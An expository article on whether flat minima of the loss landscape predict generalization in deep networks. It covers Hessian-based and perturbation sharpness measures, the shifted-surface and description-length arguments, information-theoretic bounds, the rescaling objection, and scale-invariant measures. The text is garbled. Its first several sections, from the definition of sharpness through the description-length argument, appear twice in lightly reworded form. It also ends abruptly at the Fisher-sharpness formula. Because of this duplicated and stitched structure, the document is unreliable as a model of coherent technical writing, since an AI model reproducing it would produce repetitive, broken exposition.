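# Sharpness of the loss landscape and generalization: information-theoretic bounds and the evidence from deep networks

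## What sharpness is and why it might predict generalization

Sharpness measures how quickly a neural network's loss rises when its weights move away from the values that training found. The loss is a number that grows with the network's mistakes, and the weights are the adjustable numbers, often millions or billions, that determine what the network computes. The network is at a flat minimum if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and at a sharp minimum if they raise it steeply. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning they do better on data they did not train on.

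The idea that flat minima generalize better is appealing because low training loss alone doesn't explain why a network generalizes. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that neural networks have enough parameters to fit any dataset, even one with random labels. Many settings of the weights therefore fit the same training data, and some of them perform badly on new data. Flatness is one possible explanation for the difference, and a convenient one because anyone with the network and its training data can measure it. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a survey, describes the link between flatness and generalization as a widely discussed heuristic and the actual relationship as "subtle".

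### The loss surface and the gap

Write w for the list of all the weights, z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, and ℓ(w; z) for the loss on a single example z. The training loss is the average

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ).

One can picture L as a landscape with a horizontal axis for every weight and the loss as the height. The population loss, R(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)], is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source, and it forms a second landscape over the same weights. The generalization gap is the difference in height, R(w) − L(w). Nobody can compute R exactly, so experimenters hold back a test set and use test loss minus training loss, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*

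Training moves w downhill on L, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step picks a small random batch B of examples, computes the gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) on that batch alone, and moves against it:

w ← w − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(w; z), summing over the examples z in B.

η is the step size, or learning rate. Typical batches hold 32 to 512 examples (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*). Each batch gives slightly different slopes, so the path down is noisy, and smaller batches or larger steps make it noisier. Many papers argue that this noise pushes SGD towards flat regions. This hypothesis could be true without the one about generalization, and vice versa.

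### Measuring sharpness

A model with a single weight w might have the loss L(w) = ½λw². Its minimum is at w = 0, and its second derivative, the curvature, is λ. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by ½ · λ · 0.01, which is 0.005 when λ is 1 and 0.5 when λ is 100.

With many weights, the Hessian H takes the place of λ. It is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. For a small change δ in the weights, Taylor's theorem gives

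L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

and at a minimum the gradient term is zero. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions along which the surface curves independently, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in its direction. A step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ costs ½λt², exactly as in the one-weight case. Two summaries of H are standard: the trace, which adds up all the eigenvalues, and the top eigenvalue λ_max, which is the curvature in the steepest direction.

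Other measures skip the Hessian and perturb the weights directly. Without the refinements that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) use in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, the two common ones are

- average-case sharpness: S_avg(ρ) = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), where every entry of δ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ;
- worst-case sharpness: S_max(ρ) = the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ of length at most ρ.

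As the radius ρ shrinks, average and worst-case sharpness both reduce to quantities computed from the Hessian H. For the average, we Taylor-expand the loss inside the expectation. The gradient term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The entries of δ are independent, so the only products δᵢδⱼ with a nonzero average are the squares, which average ρ². This leaves (ρ²/2) · trace(H). For the worst case at a minimum, the δ of length ρ that increases the loss most points along the top eigenvector of H and increases the loss by (ρ²/2) · λ_max.

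These measures can disagree about which of two networks is sharper. Suppose network A has two weights with curvatures 100 and 1, while network B has curvatures 60 and 60. With ρ = 0.1, A looks flatter by average-case sharpness (0.505 against 0.6), but B looks flatter by worst-case sharpness (0.3 against 0.5). A's average can exceed its own worst case because ρ is the spread of the noise on each weight in the average-case formula and the total length of the perturbation in the worst-case formula. Gaussian noise on d weights has a typical length of about ρ√d. In real networks the disagreement can be large. Keskar and colleagues sampled the surface around their sharp minima and found that it rose steeply only in a small subspace, of perhaps 5% of the dimensions. A random perturbation lies mostly outside such a subspace, so average-case sharpness can be low even when worst-case sharpness is high.

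Sharpness is also hard to measure in practice. Networks often stop short of an exact minimum, and the slope then dominates the worst-case measure at small radii. As Andriushchenko and colleagues note, the measure becomes roughly ρ times the length of the gradient, so it reveals little about curvature. Cheng and colleagues cancel the slope by adding the losses at w + δ and w − δ and subtracting twice the loss at w. The worst case is also a maximum over millions of dimensions that no one can find exactly. Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around the weights with ten iterations of an optimizer, so the number they report may understate the true maximum. At larger radii the surface is no longer quadratic, and a measure at a finite radius then depends on features that second derivatives don't capture. Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of radius usually mattered far more than the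 choice between trace and top eigenvalue. As Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) stress in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, rescaling the layers of many networks can also change the curvature without changing the function.

### The shifted surface

The more popular of the two original arguments for flatness is geometric. The test set differs from the training set by chance, so the test surface should look like the training surface moved slightly sideways. Training finds the bottom of a training valley, which is a little way up the side of the corresponding test valley. This raises the test loss slightly if the valley is wide and much more if it is narrow. In the example above, a sideways shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 in the wide valley and by 0.5 in the narrow one.

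Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, made this into a formula. If s is the shift from the training minimum to the nearest test minimum, and C is the Hessian of the test loss at that test minimum, then

test loss at the training minimum ≈ test loss at the test minimum + ½ sᵀCs.

To check it, they trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet-10, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. From each SGD solution, they continued training with very little noise, once on the training set and once on the test set, to reach the bottom of each valley. The formula fitted the results, and the shift term seemed to contribute more than the height of the test valley's floor. Since s can't be known before seeing the test set, they recommend low curvature in every direction.

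He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, tested whether the test loss curve resembles the training loss curve shifted sideways. They plotted both losses along a line through the weights of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The largest gap between the curves was 0.223, and it fell to 0.0335 after they slid the test curve sideways by 0.4. Other directions, networks and datasets behaved similarly. This is decent evidence that a sideways shift exists, at least along individual lines. However, the valleys were often steep on one side and gentle on the other, which a single curvature number cannot describe.

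The argument also depends on the shift being about the same size in sharp and flat valleys, which it may not be. Suppose that sampling noise tilts the surface instead of sliding it, so that the population loss is ½λw² and the training loss is ½λw² − gw. The training minimum is then at w = g/λ, where the population loss is g²/(2λ). With g = 0.1, the population loss is again 0.005 in the flat valley (λ = 1), but in the sharp valley (λ = 100) the minimum shifts by only 0.001 and the loss is lower, at 0.00005. So the argument depends heavily on how the shift varies with curvature, which has to be measured. In the experiments of Bradley and colleagues, noisier SGD led to flatter valleys in both networks. As the valleys flattened, the shift grew for VGG16 and shrank for ResNet-10. The combined term sᵀCs fell in both, which supports the flatness argument, though two small networks on one dataset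 can't settle it.

The generalization gap also depends on the height of the valley floor. Before comparing the training and test curves, He and colleagues shifted the test curve vertically so that both had the same lowest value. This is harmless for comparing two points in one valley, which was their purpose. But the test floor can sit higher above the training floor in one valley than in another, and this difference adds directly to the generalization gap, whatever the curvature.

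### Weights that need fewer bits

The other argument comes from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. Weights at a flat minimum take fewer bits to describe than weights at a sharp one, because they can be rounded more coarsely without ruining the fit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber draw the largest box around the weights that keeps the training error tolerable everywhere inside it. The description length of the network is then, up to a constant, the sum of −log Δwᵢ over all weights, where Δwᵢ is half the width of the box along weight i.

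In the one-weight example, suppose the weight lies between −1 and 1 and we tolerate a rise in loss of 0.005. If the curvature λ is 1, the weight may be off by 0.1 in either direction, so naming one of ten intervals is enough, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If λ is 100, the weight may be off by only 0.01, so we must name one of a hundred intervals, which takes about 6.6 bits. A hundredfold increase in curvature therefore adds about 3.3 bits per weight.

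*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied the minimum description length principle to neural networks. Under this principle, the best model minimizes the length of its own description plus the length of the description of its errors. A counting argument suggests why a short description should help on new data. At most 2ᵏ networks have a description of exactly k bits. If k is small compared with the number of training examples, it is very unlikely that any of these few networks would fit the training data well but new data badly.

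But one has to fix the code before seeing the data, since otherwise one could give the shortest name to whichever network happened to fit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also state two assumptions about the task. The first, "closeness", is that minima of the training error lie near weights that are good for the true relation, which resembles the shifted-surface idea. The second, "flatness", is that the good weights for the true relation do not all need exact values. The link between flatness and generalization depends heavily on this second assumption, because on a task whose best solutions need precise weights, a preference for flatness would steer training away from them.

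## What sharpness is and why it might predict generalization

Sharpness measures how quickly a neural network's loss rises when its weights move away from their trained values. The loss is a number that grows with the network's mistakes, and the weights are the adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them, that determine what the network computes. A network is at a sharp minimum if small changes to its weights raise the loss steeply, and at a flat minimum if they barely raise it. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima generalize better, meaning that they do better on data they did not train on.

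Sharpness is appealing as a predictor because a low training loss is weak evidence that a network will generalize. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that neural networks have enough parameters to fit any dataset, even one with random labels. Many settings of the weights therefore fit the same training data, and some of them are useless on new data. Flatness might distinguish the settings that generalize from those that don't, and anyone with the network and its training data can measure it. A recent survey, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), describes the link between flatness and generalization as a widely discussed heuristic and the actual relationship as "subtle".

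### The loss surface and the generalization gap

Write w for the list of all the weights, z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, and ℓ(w; z) for the loss on a single example z. The training loss is the average

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(w; zᵢ).

One can picture L as a landscape with a horizontal axis for every weight and the loss as the height. The population loss, R(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)], is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source, and it forms another landscape over the same weights. The generalization gap is the difference in height, R(w) − L(w). Nobody can compute R exactly, so experimenters hold back a test set and use test loss minus training loss, as Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*

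Training moves w downhill on L, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step picks a small random batch B of examples, computes the gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) on that batch alone, and moves against it:

w ← w − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(w; z), summing over the examples z in B.

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Batches typically hold 32 to 512 examples (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016, *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*). Since every batch gives slightly different slopes, the path down is noisy, and smaller batches or larger steps make it noisier. Many researchers argue that this noise pushes SGD towards flat regions. That could be true even if flatness does not predict better generalization, and vice versa.

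### Measuring sharpness

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is L(w) = ½λw². The minimum is at w = 0, and the second derivative, the curvature, is λ. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by ½ · λ · 0.01, which is 0.005 when λ is 1 and 0.5 when λ is 100.

With many weights, the Hessian H takes the place of λ. It is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to wᵢ and wⱼ. For a small change δ in the weights, Taylor's theorem gives

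L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

and at a minimum the gradient term is zero. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions along which the surface curves independently, and each eigenvalue is the curvature in its direction. A step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ costs ½λt², exactly as in the one-weight case. Two summaries of H are standard: the trace, which adds up all the eigenvalues, and the top eigenvalue λ_max, which is the curvature in the steepest direction.

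Other measures skip the Hessian and perturb the weights directly. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, give general versions that also scale the perturbation to the size of each weight. Without that scaling, they are

- average-case sharpness: S_avg(ρ) = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), where every entry of δ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ;
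- worst-case sharpness: S_max(ρ) = the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ of length at most ρ.

As the radius ρ shrinks, both measures reduce to Hessian quantities. The average case follows from Taylor-expanding the loss inside the expectation. The gradient term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. Different entries of δ are independent, so the only products δᵢδⱼ with a nonzero average are the squares, which average ρ². This leaves (ρ²/2) · trace(H). For the worst case at a minimum, the δ of length ρ that raises the loss most points along the top eigenvector of H, and the increase is (ρ²/2) · λ_max.

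These measures can disagree about which of two networks is sharper. Suppose network A has two weights with curvatures 100 and 1, while network B has curvatures 60 and 60. With ρ = 0.1, the average-case sharpness is 0.505 for A and 0.6 for B, so A looks flatter. But the worst-case sharpness is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so B looks flatter by that measure. (A's average can exceed its worst case because ρ is the spread of the noise on each weight in the average-case formula, but the total length of the perturbation in the worst-case formula. Gaussian noise on d weights has a typical length of about ρ√d.) The disagreement can be large in real networks. Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss surface around their sharp minima and found that it rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole. A random perturbation lies mostly outside such a subspace, while a worst-case search finds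 the steep directions within it.

Worst-case sharpness is also hard to measure in practice. Training often stops short of an exact minimum, and the slope then dominates the measure at small radii. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it becomes roughly ρ times the length of the gradient, so it no longer measures curvature. Cheng and colleagues cancel the slope by adding the losses at w + δ and w − δ and subtracting twice the loss at w. Another difficulty is that the worst case is a maximum over a huge number of dimensions, which no one can find exactly. Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around the weights with ten iterations of an optimizer, so their figures may understate the true maximum.

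At larger radii the loss surface is no longer quadratic, so a finite-radius measure reflects features that second derivatives don't capture. Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of radius typically mattered much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. Rescaling the layers of many networks can also change the curvature without changing the function, a problem that Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*.

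### The shifted surface

The more familiar of the two original arguments for flatness is geometric. The test set differs from the training set by chance, so the test loss surface should look like the training loss surface shifted slightly sideways. The bottom of a training valley is therefore a little way up the side of the corresponding test valley, which raises the test loss more if the valley is narrow. In the example above, a sideways shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 in the wide valley and 0.5 in the narrow one.

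Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021), in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, made this into a formula. If s is the shift from the training minimum to the nearest test minimum, and C is the Hessian of the test loss at that test minimum, then

test loss at the training minimum ≈ test loss at the test minimum + ½ sᵀCs.

To check the formula, they trained two convolutional networks (the standard design for images), VGG16 and ResNet-10, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. From each SGD solution, they continued training with very little noise, once on the training set and once on the test set, to get near the bottom of each set's loss valley. The formula fitted, and the shift term seemed to contribute more than the height of the test valley's floor. In practice, s is unknown during training because measuring it requires the test set, so they recommend low curvature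 in every direction.

In *Asymmetric Valleys*, He, Huang and Yuan (2019) tested whether the test loss curve is shifted sideways from the training loss curve. They plotted both losses along a line through the weights of a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The curves differed by at most 0.223, and by at most 0.0335 after they shifted the test curve sideways by 0.4. Results were similar for other directions, networks and datasets. This is decent evidence that the shift exists, at least along individual lines. However, the valleys were often steep on one side and gentle on the other, which a single curvature number cannot describe.

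The argument also holds only if the shift is about the same size in sharp and flat valleys, which is not obvious. Suppose that sampling noise tilts the surface instead of sliding it, so that the population loss is ½λw² and the training loss is ½λw² − gw. The training minimum is then at w = g/λ, where the population loss is g²/(2λ). With g = 0.1, the population loss in the flat valley (λ = 1) is again 0.005. In the sharp valley (λ = 100), the minimum moves by only 0.001 and the population loss is 0.00005, so the solution in the sharp valley is now the better one.

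The flatness argument therefore depends heavily on how the shift varies with curvature, which has to be measured. Bradley and colleagues found that noisier SGD led to flatter valleys in both networks they tested, VGG16 and ResNet-10. As the valleys flattened, the shift grew for VGG16 but shrank for ResNet-10. The combined term sᵀCs fell in both cases, which favours the flatness argument, though two networks on one dataset can't settle it.

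The generalization gap also depends on how far the minimum of the test loss lies above the minimum of the training loss. He and colleagues removed this offset before comparing their curves by shifting the test curve vertically until the two minima matched. The shift is harmless when comparing two points in one valley, which was their purpose. But the offset can differ between valleys, and that difference contributes directly to the generalization gap, whatever the curvature.

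### Weights that need fewer bits

The other argument comes from *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a 1994 conference paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. At a sharp minimum, the weights have to be written down with high precision, because a small rounding error ruins the fit. At a flat minimum, rough values are enough, and they take fewer bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew the largest box around the weights that kept the training error tolerable everywhere inside. The description length of the network is then the sum of −log Δwᵢ over all weights, where Δwᵢ is half the width of the box along weight i.

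In the one-weight example, suppose the weight lies between −1 and 1 and a rise in loss of 0.005 is tolerable. With λ = 1, the weight can be off by 0.1 in either direction, so it is enough to specify one of ten intervals, which takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. With λ = 100, it can be off by only 0.01, so there are a hundred intervals to choose from and specifying one takes about 6.6 bits.

The minimum description length principle favours the model for which the model and its errors together take the fewest bits to describe. Hinton and van Camp (1993) applied it to networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. A short description should help on new data because few networks have one. At most 2ᵏ networks can have a description of exactly k bits. If k is small compared with the number of training examples, it is very unlikely that any of those networks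 would fit the training data well and everything else badly.

But we have to fix the code before seeing the data, since otherwise we could give the shortest name to whichever network happened to fit. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also make two assumptions about the task. "Closeness" means, roughly, that minima of the training error lie near weights that are good for the true relation, which is related to the shifted-surface idea. "Flatness" means that modelling the true relation does not require exact values for all the weights. The argument depends heavily on flatness, because on a task whose best solutions need precise weights, a preference for flat minima would steer training away from them. Fan and colleagues found something like this in practice. Networks trained on more data generalized far better than networks trained on a small dataset, even though they sat at sharper points of the small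 dataset's loss surface.

### KL divergence and mutual information

Modern bounds replace the boxes with two quantities from information theory. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P. In bits, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) · log₂(Q(w)/P(w)).

Suppose a weight has four possible values and P, the distribution before training, gives each a probability of ¼. If two of the values fit the data equally well, Q can be (½, ½, 0, 0), and the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If only one value fits, Q must be (1, 0, 0, 0), and the divergence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The calculation is the same as with the boxes. A uniform distribution on an interval of width 0.2 has a divergence of 3.3 bits from a uniform distribution on the surrounding interval of width 2. Swapping P and Q in any of these examples makes the divergence infinite.

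Mutual information applies this to training as a whole. Let S be the random training set and W the final weights. The mutual information I(W; S) is the KL divergence of the distribution of W given S from the overall distribution of W, averaged over S. Suppose there are two equally likely training sets, and a single weight always ends at 0 after one and at 1 after the other. The final weight then identifies the training set, so I(W; S) is 1 bit. If noise flips the final weight with probability ¼, its two values have probabilities ¾ and ¼ given the training set, but ½ and ½ overall, and the mutual information drops to ¾ · log₂ 1.5 + ¼ · log₂ 0.5 ≈ 0.19 bits.

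Weights that carry little information about the training set are unlikely to have fit its accidental patterns. Flatness is relevant because adding noise to the weights at a flat minimum reduces this information while barely raising the training loss.

### Gap, test error and rankings

Studies of sharpness differ in what they try to predict, and the choice can change the result. Take four invented models:

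| Model | Sharpness | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C | 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D | 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The usual score for such comparisons is the Kendall rank correlation, τ. It equals the number of pairs of models that both columns put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. Sharpness and gap agree on five and disagree only on B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Sharpness and test loss agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so τ = 0. Model A has the smallest gap largely because it fits its training data poorly. If all four models had reached nearly the same training loss, the gap and the test loss would have ranked them almost identically, which is one reason to compare only well-trained models.

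Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019) predict the gap in error rate, and Cheng and colleagues predict the gap in loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues focus on test error and report a similar trend for the gap. Keskar and colleagues use "generalization gap" differently, to mean the drop in test accuracy when a network trains with large batches instead of small ones.

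### Correlation, guarantee and cause

"Flatter minima generalize better" can mean that, among the networks people train, the flatter ones tend to have smaller generalization gaps. It can also mean that flatness guarantees a small gap, or that making a given network flatter would shrink its gap. People often conflate these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

Comparisons across many trained models can measure how well sharpness correlates with generalization. Andriushchenko and colleagues separate a strong hypothesis, that the two are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well while sharp models may or may not. Even a high rank correlation (Kendall's τ) would not show that sharpness affects generalization. Jiang and colleagues warn that a training setting such as the batch size could change both sharpness and the generalization gap without either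 affecting the other.

A proven generalization guarantee can still be uninformative about real networks. According to Jiang and colleagues, almost all bounds that existed when they wrote were vacuous for deep learning, meaning too large to rule anything out. A valid bound also doesn't imply that the quantity in it correlates with generalization in the expected direction. The VC dimension, a classical measure of how many patterns a model class can fit, appears in valid bounds, but Andriushchenko and colleagues note that it typically correlates with generalization in the wrong direction.

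One counterexample is enough to disprove an unconditional guarantee that flat solutions generalize. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) provides one, a small network with arbitrarily flat solutions that badly overfit noisy labels. Flatness could still correlate with generalization, since gradient descent did not converge to such solutions in the paper's experiments. Solvable models like this one are most useful for finding the conditions on which a claim depends. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), for instance, the pattern of noise in the labels determines whether SGD drifts towards flat or sharp solutions. These results do not settle whether large networks meet the same conditions.

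Testing the causal claim requires changing the sharpness and measuring how the gap changes. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method intended to reduce sharpness by lowering the loss at the worst nearby weights, often improves accuracy, but flatness may not be the reason. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that networks trained with SAM often ended up sharper than ordinary ones by their measures. Cheng and colleagues make the related point that a quantity can work well as a penalty during training without explaining the differences between trained models.

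The oldest intervention has the same problem. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points, adding a penalty on sharp minima for one network in each pair. The ordinary networks' test error was 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier, while the penalized networks' was at most 0.25 points above it. But the penalty also switched off all but one of the hidden units, and a network that small might have avoided overfitting even at a sharp minimum.

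## How rescaling the weights changes sharpness but not the network

Rescaling a network's layers can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. For this reason, Dinh and colleagues argued in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* that the usual measures of sharpness cannot explain generalization as they stand. Much of the later work on measuring sharpness tries to fix this problem.

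### The rescaling argument

Many networks apply the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) between layers. If α is positive, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z). Multiplying the weights of one layer by α therefore multiplies that layer's output by α, and dividing the next layer's weights by α undoes the change. The network gives the same output on every input, so its training loss, population loss and generalization gap stay the same.

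Rescaling the weights can change the curvature of the loss without changing the function the network computes. For example, the model f(x) = abx has two weights, a and b. With a single training example x = 1 and target 1, its loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero wherever ab = 1. At these points the second derivative is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 1, so the trace of the Hessian is a² + b². Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 moves the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), which leaves the function unchanged but raises the trace from 2 to 100.01. One eigenvalue is zero at both points, because the loss stays at zero along the curve ab = 1. The other equals the trace, so the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, also rises from 2 to 100.01.

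Rescaling whole layers works the same way, dividing the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplying the second layer's by α². Any minimum with some curvature has a positive entry on the diagonal of its Hessian, so a suitable α can make the trace and the top eigenvalue arbitrarily large. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling deeper networks can often raise many eigenvalues at once, so a measure that leaves out a few steep directions has the same problem.

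Measures with a finite radius have the same weakness. At (10, 0.1), a perturbation of length 0.1 can set b to zero, which makes the network's output zero and raises the loss by 0.5. At (1, 1), no perturbation of that length raises the loss by more than about 0.011. The general proof likewise shrinks one layer until a permitted perturbation can set it to zero. Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum fails for a different reason. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, that region extends without limit along the equivalent weight settings, so its volume is infinite and every minimum counts as equally flat.

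Dinh and colleagues also make a broader objection, which applies even without ReLU. One can describe the same functions with new parameters η, where w = g(η). If J is the matrix of derivatives of g, the Hessian at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, and a suitable g can make a chosen minimum flatter or sharper than the others. KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because a change of parameters transforms both distributions and doesn't change the divergence between them. The description-length argument for flatness therefore depends on a particular prior over the weights, which curvature alone doesn't specify.

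### What survives the argument

Rescaling the weights can make any minimum with some curvature arbitrarily sharp without changing how well the network generalizes. Low raw sharpness is therefore not necessary for good generalization, and raw sharpness measured at arbitrary weights does not determine how well a network generalizes.

Rescaling can increase sharpness more freely than it can reduce it. In the two-weight model, a² + b² can grow without limit along the curve ab = 1, but it can't fall below 2. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) prove something similar in *Flatness and Generalization* for two-layer networks learning a target that depends on only a few directions of the input. They show that some interpolators (models that fit their training data exactly) generalize badly and, with ReLU, remain at least about √n times as sharp as the flattest interpolator even after the best rescaling,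 where n is the number of training examples. The rescaling objection therefore doesn't necessarily rule out a claim about the very flattest solutions, at least in this setting.

The rescaling argument also doesn't rule out a link between flatness and generalization among the weights that training reaches. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima found by standard training, those that generalized well tended to be flatter. Training can also settle at some weights but not at others that compute the same function. For a quadratic loss, gradient descent with step size η is stable only if the largest curvature is at most 2/η. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) extends this classical condition to SGD. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, so gradient descent could settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

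Weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, also distinguishes the two points. That sum is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) use this effect of weight decay to answer Dinh and colleagues in *Flatness After All?*. They argue that good minima under weight decay cannot be arbitrarily sharp unless the model is arbitrarily confident in its mistakes.

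I think this reply only goes so far, because researchers usually compare networks trained with different settings.

A network trained with strong weight decay has smaller weights than one trained without it, so the difference in their raw sharpness reflects both the scale of the weights and any difference in what the networks have learned.

### Perturbations scaled to the weights

Adaptive sharpness removes the effect of scale by perturbing large weights more than small ones. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define its worst-case form as the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w) over all δ with

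Σ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ².

In the average-case form, the noise on weight i has standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. For a small radius, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this becomes

(ρ²/2) · Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

In the two-weight model, the sum is a²b² + b²a² = 2(ab)², which is 2 at (1, 1), at (10, 0.1) and everywhere else on the curve.

In general, if a rescaling multiplies weight i by cᵢ, it also multiplies the permitted perturbations of that weight by cᵢ, so the perturbed networks compute the same functions as before. This argument works for any set of factors that preserves the network's function, including a separate factor for each hidden unit, a symmetry that *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that it also covers the main rescalings in residual networks and vision transformers. In transformers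 the invariance is partly approximate, because the usual activation function, GELU, only roughly shares ReLU's scaling property.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether correcting sharpness for weight scale matters in practice by training networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, and amounts of weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The rank correlation with the generalization gap was 0.174 for ordinary worst-case sharpness and 0.636 for the adaptive version. The change was largest for weight decay, where the correlation rose from −0.297 to 0.534, as expected if differences in weight size had been distorting the ordinary measure. For dropout, the correlation fell from 0.102 to −0.092.

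Adaptive sharpness can still change when something is added to the weights without changing the network's function. A classifier's last layer produces one score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But it changes the sizes of the weights, and adaptive sharpness changes with them. Cheng and colleagues treat invariance to rescaling as desirable but not required, since it doesn't guarantee invariance to other changes that preserve the function.

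### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, derived a scaled measure from an account of why flatness should help. They split a network at one layer into the features φ that the earlier layers compute and the weights W that act on those features. A new example that resembles a training example has slightly different features, say φ + Aφ for some small matrix A. Since

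W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ,

changing the features has the same effect as changing the weights by WA. A network that tolerates such weight changes therefore also tolerates new examples near the old ones. The changes are proportional to W, which is why rescaling cancels.

Averaging the second-order effect over random A gives, up to a constant,

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · tr(H_st), summing over all pairs of units s and t in the layer.

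Here w_s is the list of weights into unit s, and H_st is the block of second derivatives with respect to w_s and w_t. In the two-weight model, choosing b as the layer gives κ = b²a² = 1 at both points. Rescaling whole layers or single neurons does not change the measure.

The derivation assumes that the correct label stays the same when the features change slightly, which Petzka and colleagues consider reasonable for image classification. It also assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the training examples represent the data well. Without these assumptions, κ is still invariant, but the derivation no longer connects it to generalization.

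For the last layer of a softmax classifier, κ also survives adding the same vector to every class's weights. However, some recent work replaces it with an upper bound that is easier to compute, and Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, shows that the bound does not survive. For a single example with features h and predicted probabilities p, the bound is

‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · (1 − ‖p‖²).

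With two classes and one feature equal to 1, the class weights (1, −1) and (11, 9) give identical probabilities, about 0.88 and 0.12. Relative flatness is 0.42 in both cases, but the upper bound rises from 0.42 to 42.4. Subtracting the average of the class weights from each class's weights before computing the bound removes the difference. The problem matters most when the bound is used as a training penalty, because it can push two classifiers with identical outputs in different directions.

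### Curvature in the Fisher metric

A more ambitious repair measures distance by how much the network's predictions change. The Fisher information matrix G does this for small steps. It is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of a label drawn from the model's own predictions. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define

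S_R = tr(G⁻¹H).

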